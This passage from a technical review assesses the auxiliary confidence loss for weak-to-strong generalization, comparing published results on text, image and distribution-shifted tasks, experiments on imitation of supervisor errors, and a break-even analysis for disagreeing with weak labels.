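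The two largest gains are on HH-RLHF with Qwen-14B as the student, where the naive baseline did poorly. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, Qwen-14B reached 66.0 percent accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, while the smaller Qwen-7B reached 68.5. The confidence loss raised Qwen-14B to 67.7, still below Qwen-7B without the loss. The three other alternatives in the comparison also raised Qwen-14B's accuracy, to between 67.5 and 69.2. As on BoolQ under Qwen-1.8B, most of the gain may come from a poor baseline that almost any change would have improved.

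These gains also didn't depend on a wide capability gap. Qwen-14B improved by 1.3 points when supervised by Qwen-7B, which has half as many parameters, and by 1.7 points when supervised by Qwen-1.8B. Based on the 2023 results, we would expect no benefit for the first pair. The paper doesn't report supervisor or ceiling accuracy for this comparison, so we can't calculate PGR or measure the gap by ability instead of size.

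Xu and colleagues state that they ran at least three seeds, but they give no spread between them, and the test used for SciQ also casts doubt on whether the larger models' results here are averages over those seeds. Each preference dataset has 4,000 test pairs, so the accuracy of a single run is a multiple of 0.025 points. All 30 accuracies for the Qwen pairs on these datasets are multiples of 0.025, and all 15 on Amazon Polarity are multiples of 0.1. Averages over three runs would usually fall between these multiples, as many of the GPT-2 figures do. The Qwen rows, which include the two largest changes in the table, therefore look like single runs or medians.

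In the paper's printed formula for the loss, the weight β multiplies the term for the weak labels, and 1 − β multiplies the term for the student's own hardened predictions. The paper also states that β rises from 0 to its maximum during the warm-up. Taken literally, this means the student starts by learning only from its own untrained guesses, which is the reverse of the 2023 method. This is probably a notation error, but if the code does the same thing, the comparison tests a different loss.

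The paper's own method uses reverse cross-entropy for the labels that the supervisor is least sure of and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. It beat the confidence loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons, usually by less than half a point. Its authors chose its settings the same way as those for the confidence loss, from four options, so it had no tuning advantage. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where the confidence loss ran at its default settings. However, the paper doesn't report which warm-up or mixing weight worked best, though the authors must have had those results to choose the settings. They would have been the most useful part for anyone deciding how to use the confidence loss.

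### Filtering as an alternative

Other work from 2026 adds little direct evidence on classification. *Gradient Transformer* (2026) uses the confidence loss as a baseline for text generation. Its method is meant to protect clients' data, while the weak-to-strong baselines require the small and large models to share that data.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used some of the same question datasets, including SciQ, but did not run the confidence loss. They kept the training method fixed and compared ways of choosing which weak labels to train on. Their own method uses a small neural network to estimate from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's answer is right. For multiple-choice questions, they trained this network on labeled exam questions from another dataset, MMLU, then trained the student on the answers with the highest estimates.

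The trust-function results may look far better than any for the confidence loss, but they use a different score, called recovery. Recovery measures progress from the student's accuracy before training, while PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. The two scores can differ greatly. With OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B, the average accuracy over five datasets was 43.1 percent for the supervisor, 73.8 for the untrained student, 74.7 after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2 after training on true ones. Training on the randomly chosen labels therefore gives a recovery of 12 percent but a PGR of 83 percent. Selecting labels with the trust function raised accuracy to 80.9, or 96 percent recovery.

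Measured by recovery, the confidence loss had plenty of room to improve on training with randomly chosen labels. The PGR of 83 percent from those labels seems to suggest otherwise, but most of that score reflects what the student could do before training. Selecting the labels that the supervisor was most confident about made almost no difference, with an accuracy of 75.1 percent. The trust function did much better, but it needed labeled questions from a similar task, as did the classifier that Lang, Huang and Li trained on ARC.

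Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe label selection as separate from changes to the training procedure, so a developer could in principle combine it with the confidence loss, but this would probably often do harm. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98 percent of the selected labels were correct. Suppose a student would get 80 of 100 such questions right on its own. If it kept its own answers, it would correct at most 2 wrong labels and reject at least 18 correct ones. The selected questions are probably easier than average, so the student might get 95 right, but it would still reject at least 3 correct labels while correcting at most 2 wrong ones.

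## Image classifiers and shifted test data

Three studies have tested the confidence loss on image classification. The loss gave a clear gain on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and small gains on several other datasets, but it left the student far below its supervisor on two sets of drawings and infographics. One of the studies also tested the loss on data that differ from the supervisor's training data. The loss changed the image results by about one point in either direction, and on text it usually did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

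### The loss with more than two classes

With K classes, student and supervisor each give K probabilities that add up to 1, and cross-entropy sums over the classes:

CE(f, q) = −Σ q_k · log f_k

With many classes, the loss mixes the same two terms as with two, but the hardened prediction has to change because a single cut-off on one probability can't pick one class out of many. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the hardened prediction to 1 for the student's most likely class and 0 for all the others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* describes a version that does this only when the student's probability passes a confidence threshold. This threshold determines whether the student's answer is used, whereas the 2023 threshold, which split examples evenly between two classes, determined what that answer was.

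Suppose the supervisor assigns a photo probabilities of 0.5 for "husky", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "fox", while the student assigns 0.6 to "wolf". With a mixing weight of 0.5, the target for "wolf" is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65, which raises the student's confidence in that label. With a weight of 0.2, the target is 0.44, which lowers the student's confidence but is still just above the 0.40 target for "husky".

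The 2023 safeguard against drift, balancing the classes within a batch, is no longer possible with 1,000 equally common classes, because a batch of 32 images contains on average only about 0.03 images per class. The student's early predictions are also much less accurate. An untrained yes/no classifier is right about half the time, but an untrained classifier for 1,000 categories is right about once in 1,000 images. Training that relies on the student's own predictions too early will therefore reinforce almost only errors, unless the student can already distinguish some of the categories.

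### ImageNet with AlexNet as the supervisor

The 2023 paper includes one ImageNet experiment, which used naive finetuning without the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. PGR was 57.8 percent for a DINO ResNet-50 and 41.5 percent for the stronger DINO ViT-B/8.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) again used AlexNet and the ViT-B/8 and added the confidence loss, training only a linear classifier on top of the frozen DINO model. Over ten runs, accuracy was 66.8 percent with naive finetuning and 68.3 percent with the confidence loss. The supervisor's accuracy was 54.9 percent and the ceiling was 74.5 percent, so the loss raised PGR from 61 to 68 percent. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.1 points, so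 chance in training can't explain the gain. This is the strongest evidence that the loss helps on images.

Naive finetuning recovered 61 percent of the gap here and 41.5 percent in 2023 with the same pair of architectures, a difference almost three times the size of the gain from the loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports better accuracy for this pair than the 2023 paper, without any confidence term. Its only stated change was to make the classifier on top of DINO a weighted average of 100 separate classifiers. Changing how that classifier is trained may improve a student trained on AlexNet's labels more than adding the loss does.

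### Gains of a point or less

Guo and colleagues ran many comparisons, but the student clearly trained on weak labels alone in only seven of them. In the others, it also saw true labels or the paper doesn't say. Of the seven, five use CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 categories), one uses ImageNet and one uses iNaturalist (photos of more than 8,000 species). The baseline is knowledge distillation, which trains the student to match the supervisor's probabilities and so corresponds to naive finetuning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the widest gap between supervisor and ceiling first.

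| Data | Student | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive | Confidence loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 73.32 | 74.48 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 66.85 | 75.26 | 72.13 | 72.51 | +0.38 |
| iNaturalist | ViT-B | 67.42 | 75.28 | 71.57 | 71.73 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 79.90 | 77.92 | 78.25 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.90 | 78.27 | 78.81 | +0.54 |
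| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 77.20 | 76.45 | 76.37 | −0.08 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.32 | 82.38 | +0.06 |

The auxiliary confidence loss improved accuracy in six cases and reduced it slightly in one. The ImageNet gain is only 30 of 50,000 test images, effectively a tie. The largest gain comes at the widest gap between the weak and strong models, and the rank correlation between gap and gain is about 0.7.

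The CIFAR-100 students seem to have started without pretraining, so whatever they knew came from the weak labels. That removes the usual reason for trusting the student. If, as is common in distillation, teacher and student trained on the same images, the labels would also have been more accurate than the supervisor's test accuracy. A gain of 1.2 points under those conditions is weak evidence of how the loss would affect a pretrained student that already knows the task.

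Their few-shot experiments, in which a model learns new categories from a handful of examples, also fit the gap pattern. The student alone reached 65.1 percent. With supervisors at 59.2 and 60.6 percent, the loss beat distillation by 1.7 and 0.6 points. With supervisors at 65.3 and 66.5 percent, which were as good as the student, it trailed distillation by about 0.2 points. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, the supervisors were within about two points of the student, and the loss did worse than distillation in three of four cases, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. These runs may have mixed in other labels, so they are weaker evidence than the seven in the table.

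Guo and colleagues' own proposal is an adaptive loss that sets the mixing weight separately for each image. Their printed formula simplifies to

β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

where p_s is the student's probability for its own favorite class and p_w its probability for the supervisor's favorite. The weight is 0.5 when the two agree and falls as the student disagrees more confidently. A student that gives its own class 0.8 and the supervisor's class 0.1 gets a weight of only 0.11. This is the reverse of the stated aim, which was to let a confident student rely on itself, so either the formula has an error or the method works for another reason. It beat the fixed loss in all seven cases, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, though it was the proposed method and the fixed loss a baseline. In Jeon and colleagues' ImageNet runs the order was reversed, with 67.9 percent for the adaptive loss against 68.3.

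### CLIP as the student

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used smaller image classifiers to supervise CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Their main dataset, DomainNet, has images of the same 345 kinds of object in six visual styles. They trained the supervisor on true labels, had it label a separate set of images for training CLIP, and tested CLIP on a third set, using five random seeds.

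CLIP was trained in two ways. A linear probe trains a new classifier on CLIP's image features and does not use its text encoder. Prompt tuning compares each image with the text of every class name and learns only a few word-like inputs that are added to the names. The table gives accuracy in percent, with distillation as the naive baseline, and orders the styles by their ceiling.

| Style | Supervisor | Ceiling | Probe, naive | Probe, confidence loss | Prompts, naive | Prompts, confidence loss |
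|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 46.7 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| Infograph | 31.7 | 50.8 | 35.8 | 18.4 | 36.0 | 21.0 |
| Sketch | 52.3 | 66.6 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 58.5 |
| Painting | 67.9 | 72.2 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Clipart | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Real photos | 85.1 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

The auxiliary confidence loss did worse than distillation in nine of 12 comparisons, and its three gains were all below 0.4 points. On Infograph, the linear probe trained with the loss ended 13 points below its supervisor, a PGR of about −70 percent, compared with 21 percent for distillation. Li and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy on one-hot labels, which discards the supervisor's uncertainty. The loss beat that weaker baseline in eight of 12 comparisons, so whether it helps depends partly on which baseline counts as naive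 finetuning.

The confidence loss hurts most where even the ceiling model is right only about half the time. Li and colleagues note that, without training, CLIP recognizes little in Quickdraw, a dataset of quick doodles. A student that starts out knowing so little reinforces mostly wrong answers. Without class balancing, it could also collapse into predicting only a few classes, although the paper doesn't report how its predictions were spread or the formula for the loss.

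The difference between the probe and prompts supports the same conclusion. The probe has to learn all 345 categories from the weak labels, while a prompt-tuned student encodes the meanings of the class names from the start. Relative to distillation, the loss did better with prompts than with the probe on five of the six styles. On Quickdraw, it trailed distillation by 17.6 points with the probe and by 3.7 with prompts.

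Li and colleagues then gave CLIP five different supervisors on Clipart. Under all five, the loss did worse than distillation with a linear probe, by 0.2 to 3.4 points, but better with prompts, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The gain with prompts was largest under the weakest supervisor (51.3 percent accurate) and only 0.3 points under the strongest (69.5 percent). The student, the data and the loss were the same in both cases, so whether the loss helped depended on how the student was trained.

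The paper's other tests gave mixed results. When BLIP, another image-and-text model, replaced CLIP, the loss did worse than distillation in 11 of 12 comparisons on the six styles, again with the worst results on Infograph and Quickdraw. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles, it beat distillation in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. It also beat distillation by about two points on Clipart with two named versions of CLIP, even with the linear probe, where it had done worse on Clipart earlier. The supervisor's accuracy on Clipart was 67.2 percent in the main test but 57.5 and 60.8 percent in these two tests, so something besides the student had changed.

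### Images from new places and times

In the 2023 setup, the supervisor's training data and the data it labels come from the same source. Jeon and colleagues instead trained supervisors on one source and had them label data from another, reasoning that people will also have to judge unfamiliar material. They then tested the student on the second source.

The shifted test data came from new camera locations in iWildCam (animal photographs from automatic cameras), new hospitals in Camelyon17 (tissue slides for detecting cancer) and a different period in fMoW (satellite images). AlexNet supervised DINO ViT-B/8 as before, and each figure is the average of ten runs. The confidence loss came from Burns and colleagues' original code, though the paper doesn't explain how that code was adapted to many classes. Every method's settings were tuned on validation data, which is fairer to the loss than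 using its defaults.

| Data | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive | Confidence loss | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 94.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| fMoW | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.7 | 24.8 | −1.3 | −4.0 |

Naive finetuning almost stopped working under the shift, and the auxiliary confidence loss did not fix this. The loss added about a point on two datasets and took away about a point on fMoW. Runs varied by 1.4 to 2.7 points, so all three differences are smaller than 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

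Two further sets of runs, with supervisors of different architectures or trained on different subsets of the data, provide a little more evidence. In every set, the loss did better than naive finetuning on Camelyon17 and worse on fMoW. On iWildCam, it did better in some sets and worse in others. Camelyon17 is the only image dataset here with just two classes, the case the loss was designed for.

### Image results and the capability gap

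In some image experiments, the auxiliary confidence loss helps more when the gap between the weak and strong models is wider. This pattern holds in Guo and colleagues' seven comparisons and for prompt-tuned CLIP with five supervisors. It fails across the DomainNet styles, where Infograph has the widest gap (19 points) but one of the two worst results. It also fails under distribution shift, where the loss had an effect of about one point despite gaps of 31 to 51 points.

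Part of the trouble is that the gap is measured against a ceiling set by training on true labels. On iWildCam, a linear classifier on DINO's features reaches 94.8 percent accuracy when trained on true labels, but only 46.8 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels. The ceiling is irrelevant when the loss starts to favor the student's answers, because those answers are 46.8 percent accurate or worse.

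The changes from the loss on BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA roughly followed the order of the naive student's lead over its supervisor. On Jeon and colleagues' four datasets they follow it exactly, with leads of 11.9 points on ImageNet, 3.0 on iWildCam, 0.9 on Camelyon17 and −0.5 on fMoW. But the lead doesn't explain the DomainNet results. On Infograph, the distilled student was four points ahead of its supervisor, and the loss still lowered its score by 15 to 17 points. With hundreds of classes, a student can be better than its supervisor and still be wrong most of the time.

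### Llama and Qwen on shifted text

Jeon and colleagues tested further pairs of models and averaged PGR over their classification tasks. Compared with naive finetuning, the auxiliary confidence loss raised PGR by 0.2 to 8 points in all four image pairs and lowered it by 0.2 to 1.6 points in all four text pairs.

Their main text experiments show the same thing in more detail. In Amazon-WILDS, a model predicts a product review's rating, and the shifted data comes from reviewers absent from the supervisor's training data. In the medical test, the supervisor learned from Indian medical exam questions and labeled American ones. All figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

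| Data | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Ceiling | Naive | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, shifted | Llama 1B → 8B | 68.17 | 72.15 | 68.60 | 68.19 |
| Reviews, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 66.34 | 70.78 | 67.69 | 67.12 |
| Reviews, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → 14B | 66.34 | 75.66 | 70.97 | 70.82 |
| Medical, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 7B | 25.70 | 27.60 | 26.00 | 26.30 |
| Medical, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 70B | 25.70 | 36.37 | 27.57 | 27.54 |
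| Reviews, no shift | Llama 1B → 8B | 69.74 | 71.33 | 70.23 | 70.02 |
| Reviews, no shift | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 67.71 | 69.42 | 68.61 | 68.18 |

The auxiliary confidence loss did worse in six of the seven comparisons, including both without a shift, so the shift didn't cause the failure. The differences are small, from 0.03 to 0.57 points, but on the four review tests with 7B and 8B students they are more than three times the standard error calculated from the reported variation. On unshifted reviews with Qwen, where the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is under two points, a drop of 0.43 points cut PGR from 53 to 27 percent.

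The only gain was with the 7B Meditron, on a task that neither model could do. The supervisor scored 25.7 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent if the questions have four options.

Most of these gaps are under five points, so the 2023 results would predict no benefit. The 14B Qwen and the 70B Meditron had gaps of nine to 11 points, but with the confidence loss they still scored 0.15 and 0.03 points below naive finetuning.

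## Experiments on imitation and planted label errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied how the confidence loss changes the student, mainly on text classification. Students trained with the loss copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes and lost less accuracy late in training. When the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made copying trivial, almost all of the loss's benefit disappeared.

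### Overfitting to weak labels

A student trained on weak labels can overfit within the first pass over the data, because its supervisor's errors follow patterns. If the supervisor tends to accept any answer that repeats words from the question, each new example of this kind trains the student to make the same error. Overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorizes individual training examples, takes repeated passes.

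Burns and colleagues compared three versions of each student: the one at the end of training, the one that best matched the weak labels on validation data, and the one that scored best on true labels. They call choosing the third version cheating. Its lead over the first version is the accuracy the student reached and then lost by the end of training, and its lead over the second is the accuracy missed by using weak labels to decide when to stop.

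| Student-supervisor pairs | Training | True-label stopping compared with | Gain in performance gap recovered (PGR), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Naive | End of training | 15 |
| All | Naive | Weak-label stopping | 10 |
| Large gaps | Naive | Weak-label stopping | 15 |
| Large gaps | Confidence loss | Weak-label stopping | About 5 |

The last two rows are the evidence that the loss reduces overfitting. At large gaps, a naively trained student missed about 15 points of PGR because it stopped at the wrong moment, while one trained with the loss missed only about 5. The researchers note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. That luck should inflate both rows by a similar amount, so it could explain some of the remaining 5 points but probably not the 10-point difference between the two students.

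If both methods could stop training at the ideal moment, the confidence loss's lead at large gaps would shrink by about 10 points. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, where the loss added about 55 points, most of the gain would remain. The loss must therefore raise the student's peak performance as well as protect it from training too long.

The last row also shows that the best possible stopping rule would have added only about 5 points at large gaps, so weak-label stopping can't have lowered the confidence loss's results by much more than that.

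### Comparing studies that stop differently

The stopping rule can change how much the confidence loss appears to help. In the first two rows of the table, naive finetuning scored about 5 points higher with weak-label stopping than with training to the end. A study that trains every student to the end therefore weakens its naive baseline, and may credit the confidence loss with a gain that weak-label stopping alone would have provided. More passes over the data could make this problem worse.

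A clean validation set has the opposite effect and would reduce the measured benefit by about 10 points at large gaps, because it would add about 15 points to the naive student and 5 to the one trained with the loss. Shifts of this size matter for the later papers, some of which found small effects. On CosmosQA, for example, the loss raised PGR by only 6 points when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B. Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, but only if both students use the same stopping rule, and even then the rule can favor one of them.

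Later work supports the advice to stop early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that a strong model should not train too much on weak labels. A theorem in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) suggests why stopping early can work. In a simplified setting with abundant data, a student that stops while its training loss is still large already fits every correctly labeled training example. The paper adds that early stopping isn't strictly necessary in this setting, but is essential in another theoretical model where the student trains on the whole distribution of weak labels.

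Another remedy is to change the data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes two-stage training for difficult reasoning tasks, improving the supervision in the first stage and the questions in the second. Both stages raised PGR. This approach treats bad labels as the cause of overfitting, whereas the confidence loss leaves the labels unchanged and limits their influence.

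### How often students repeat mistakes

Agreement is the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that is always right would agree with a 65 percent accurate supervisor on exactly 65 percent of questions, so any agreement above that must include shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under naive finetuning was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. This held for text, chess and reward modeling, and for all model sizes.

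On text, the confidence loss lowered agreement significantly, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. Lower agreement on those questions can raise accuracy, as an invented example shows. The supervisor gets 65 of 100 questions right. A naive student gives the same answer on 62 of those 65 and on 22 of the other 35, so its agreement is 84 percent and its accuracy is 75 percent. A student trained with the loss gives the same answer on 60 of the 65 and 10 of the 35. Its agreement is 70 percent, but its accuracy is 85 percent because it loses two right answers and gains twelve.

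In this example the second student's agreement is below its accuracy, so it matches the true labels more often than it matches the labels it trained on. The researchers observed this in the few settings where the loss was most successful.

These measurements are not fully independent of the accuracy results. On a yes/no question, a student that doesn't copy the supervisor's mistake is automatically right, so lower agreement on those mistakes is partly another way of counting the gain in accuracy. The split also shows that the loss did little harm on the questions where the supervisor was right.

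Lower agreement between student and supervisor doesn't improve performance by itself. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated those labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. On chess puzzles, where both models can choose different wrong moves, larger students agreed less with their supervisors and also had lower performance gap recovered (PGR).

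### Larger students copy fewer errors

Even without the confidence loss, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues because the training objective rewards imitation, larger models have more capacity to imitate, and these runs did not use early stopping. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when they measured cross-entropy instead of agreement. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier studies of knowledge distillation had also found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions.

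This may help explain why the loss worked best for the largest students in 2023. The loss reinforces a student's own predictions, including any errors it has copied from the supervisor by the end of the warm-up, and large students may have copied fewer than small ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the largest students also had a higher mixing weight, so we can't tell from the agreement curves how much of the gain comes from size.

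### Predictable and unpredictable errors

If the ease of copying matters, two supervisors with the same accuracy could produce very different students. Burns and colleagues first tested this with naive training in a small experiment on SciQ, where they trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a medium-sized model. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 activation features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

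The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000. Their accuracies ranged from about 58 to 85 percent, and the students barely improved on them. The students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct. Agreement was still below 100 percent, probably because the data were finite and the classifier had a mild penalty on large weights.

A second version replaced these labels with true labels flipped at random, at the same error rates. The students were then much more accurate than their labels. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones about four to one among similar questions, so a student that learns the general pattern recovers the correct answer. A third version added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to that supervisor's own,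 which means the student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of the same effect. They study squared error and a student that fits the best combination of a fixed set of features. For a single supervisor, their result reduces to

student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can express

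The student copies in full the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the largest errors lie outside what the student can represent. The student can fully represent the errors of the 10-feature supervisor on SciQ, but it can hardly represent random label flips.

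The theorem requires the student's predictions to depend linearly on the labels. The confidence loss breaks this condition because it rounds the student's predictions and feeds them back into training, so the theorem doesn't cover training with this loss. Burns and colleagues had first seen gains from the loss in linear classifiers of this kind, so adding it to the SciQ experiment would have taken little extra work, but they report only naive training.

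### Six kinds of label error

The researchers did include the confidence loss in a second experiment, which used full finetuning and six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak supervisor. They made each of the other five by flipping enough true labels to match that supervisor's accuracy. The last column of the table is inferred from the experiment's design, not measured.

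| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn to copy the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | The small model's habits |
| Random | A random selection | Each flipped example separately |
| Longest prompts | Those with the most characters | The right answer, and to reverse it for long prompts |
| Shortest prompts | Those with the fewest characters | The right answer, and to reverse it for short prompts |
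| Ceiling model unsure | Those where the ceiling model has least confidence | The right answer, and to reverse it when in doubt |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Those the ceiling model answers correctly with most confidence | The right answer, and to reverse it when it is obvious |

Burns and colleagues show the PGR with and without the loss in bar charts for datasets 4, 6 and 12, but give no table of values. Datasets 6 and 12 were among the eight used to tune the method. They conclude that generalization "can vary wildly" between label sets of equal accuracy, and that the success of the methods also depends critically on the structure of the errors. Naive finetuning gave better results when the errors were harder to imitate. When errors are easy to imitate, they found that the confidence loss can still help, though they don't claim that it always does.

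Their plots of agreement during training give a better idea of when the loss might help. With a real supervisor's errors, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors, and the loss reduced this overfitting. With errors on the longest prompts, the student overfit much faster. With random errors, generalization often improved throughout training, as students learned the signal in the labels but not the errors.

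Suppose 30 of 100 labels are wrong, and by the end of the warm-up the student is right on 80 percent of questions, whether or not they are labeled correctly. It then disagrees with 24 of the 30 wrong labels and 14 of the 70 correct ones, so it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. This holds whether the wrong labels are on random prompts or on the longest ones, as long as the student hasn't yet learned the rule about length.

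Further naive training on random errors does little damage, so the loss has little to prevent. Further naive training on length-based errors teaches the student the rule, and the loss can slow this down if the student hasn't already learned it. A student that learned the rule during the warm-up will agree with most of the wrong labels, and the loss will reinforce them. The loss should therefore work best on errors that a student can learn, but learns slowly. A real supervisor's errors seem to be of this kind, at least for the 2023 models. For errors that a student learns very quickly, a shorter warm-up might work better, though it would also give the student less time to learn the task.

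The planted labels also differ from a real supervisor's labels because they don't include probabilities between 0 and 1. Flipped true labels are still 0 or 1, like the chess labels, unless the researchers softened them, which they don't mention. At the maximum mixing weight used for all but the largest students, the loss pulls a student that contradicts such a label towards a prediction of exactly 0.5. Part of any difference in results between the real and planted sets could therefore come from the missing probabilities instead of the pattern of errors.

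### Errors on hard questions

Real supervisors probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Wrong labels on these questions could harm a student by teaching it wrong answers and by depriving it of correct examples of hard cases. Burns and colleagues isolated the second effect by training models only on easy questions with true labels.

They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently answered it correctly after training on true labels. For example, if models of four increasing sizes were right, wrong, right and right on a question, its difficulty was the size of the third model. They then trained on questions up to a difficulty cutoff, kept the number of training examples the same for every cutoff, and tested on questions of all difficulties.

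Accuracy generally rose as the training data included harder questions, even though every label was correct. Smaller models' accuracy fell again once the questions became too hard for them to fit. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well.

This suggests a limit on how much the confidence loss can help. Even if it canceled the influence of every wrong label on hard questions, the student would still lack correct examples of them, much like a student trained only on easy questions. Large students would lose little accuracy from this, which fits the near-complete recovery on many datasets in 2023, but smaller students could still fall short of the ceiling.

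### When the supervisor's answer is in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the model thought. A student could match the supervisor's answers by reading that one word, without understanding the question.

| Setting | Average PGR, naive | Average PGR, confidence loss |
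|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor scored 60 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, these averages would correspond to accuracies on the original tasks of 66 percent without the loss and 84 percent with it. With the answer in the prompt, the accuracies would be 60.1 and 61.4 percent, so the benefit of the loss would fall from 18 points to about 1.3.

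This follows from the formula, because the loss can preserve a student's independent judgment but cannot create one. If a student has learned to read the supervisor's answer by the end of the warm-up, its hardened prediction is that answer. The loss then makes the student more confident in the answer, whether or not it is right.

The naive figure hardly varies between datasets because the naive student copied its supervisor almost perfectly on all of them. The spread for the confidence loss is more than twice its average. Burns and colleagues don't define the ± sign, but 0.108 is almost certainly the standard deviation between datasets. If it were a standard error, the standard deviation would be about 0.32, which is larger than the nine datasets could produce on their chart's scale of −20 to 40 percent.

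On that reading, the standard error of the average is about 0.036, so an average of 0.046 is about 1.3 standard errors above zero. If the loss had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur about a quarter of the time. The average is also a poor guide to the result on a typical dataset. For example, an invented set of nine values with one at −0.05, five at 0 and the others at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.31 has almost the same average and spread. The researchers report that results were poor in most cases, but that the loss achieved "non-trivial generalization in several tasks". In those tasks, some students must have kept judgments of their own despite the easy shortcut, and the paper doesn't explain why.

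Burns and colleagues ran this test because they expect future models to predict people much better than the students in their 2023 experiments predicted small models. The larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less, so larger models could look easier to supervise in the main experiment than they would be with human supervisors.

The added sentence overstates the problem in one respect, because it tells the student exactly what its supervisor answered. A future model would have to work out what a person would say, and would sometimes be wrong. The real case probably lies between the original tasks and this one. Where it lies matters a great deal because the decline from 0.8 to 0.046 is so steep, but the paper has no intermediate cases, such as a prompt that gives the supervisor's answer only some of the time.

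Weight decay, dropout and low-rank finetuning failed in 2023, but those results are also less conclusive for such models. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels. Methods that restrain imitation could matter more for a student that imitates well.

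## What theory predicts about disagreeing with the supervisor

The confidence loss makes students disagree with their supervisors more often, as Burns and colleagues found on text classification. Whether that raises accuracy depends on which labels the student rejects. On yes/no tasks, counting the correct and incorrect labels it rejects gives the exact condition. The best-known theorems about weak-to-strong gains concern disagreement that remains after a student has fitted the weak labels as closely as it can, so they don't show that disagreement helps in general, though they seem to. The few theorems about a confidence term don't establish when it raises accuracy.

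### The break-even rule

In this section, w is the supervisor's accuracy, not a single weak label. Let a be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats, and d the share of its wrong answers that the student rejects. On a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so

student accuracy = w · a + (1 − w) · d

Suppose the confidence loss lowers a by x and raises d by y. Accuracy changes by (1 − w) · y − w · x, which is a gain only if

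y / x > w / (1 − w)

The table gives this break-even ratio for three supervisors. The last column is for a student that copies every label and then reverses 10% of its answers at random.

| Supervisor accuracy | Break-even ratio | Supervisor errors per 100 questions | Change in accuracy from 10 random reversals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.9 | 35 | −3.0 |
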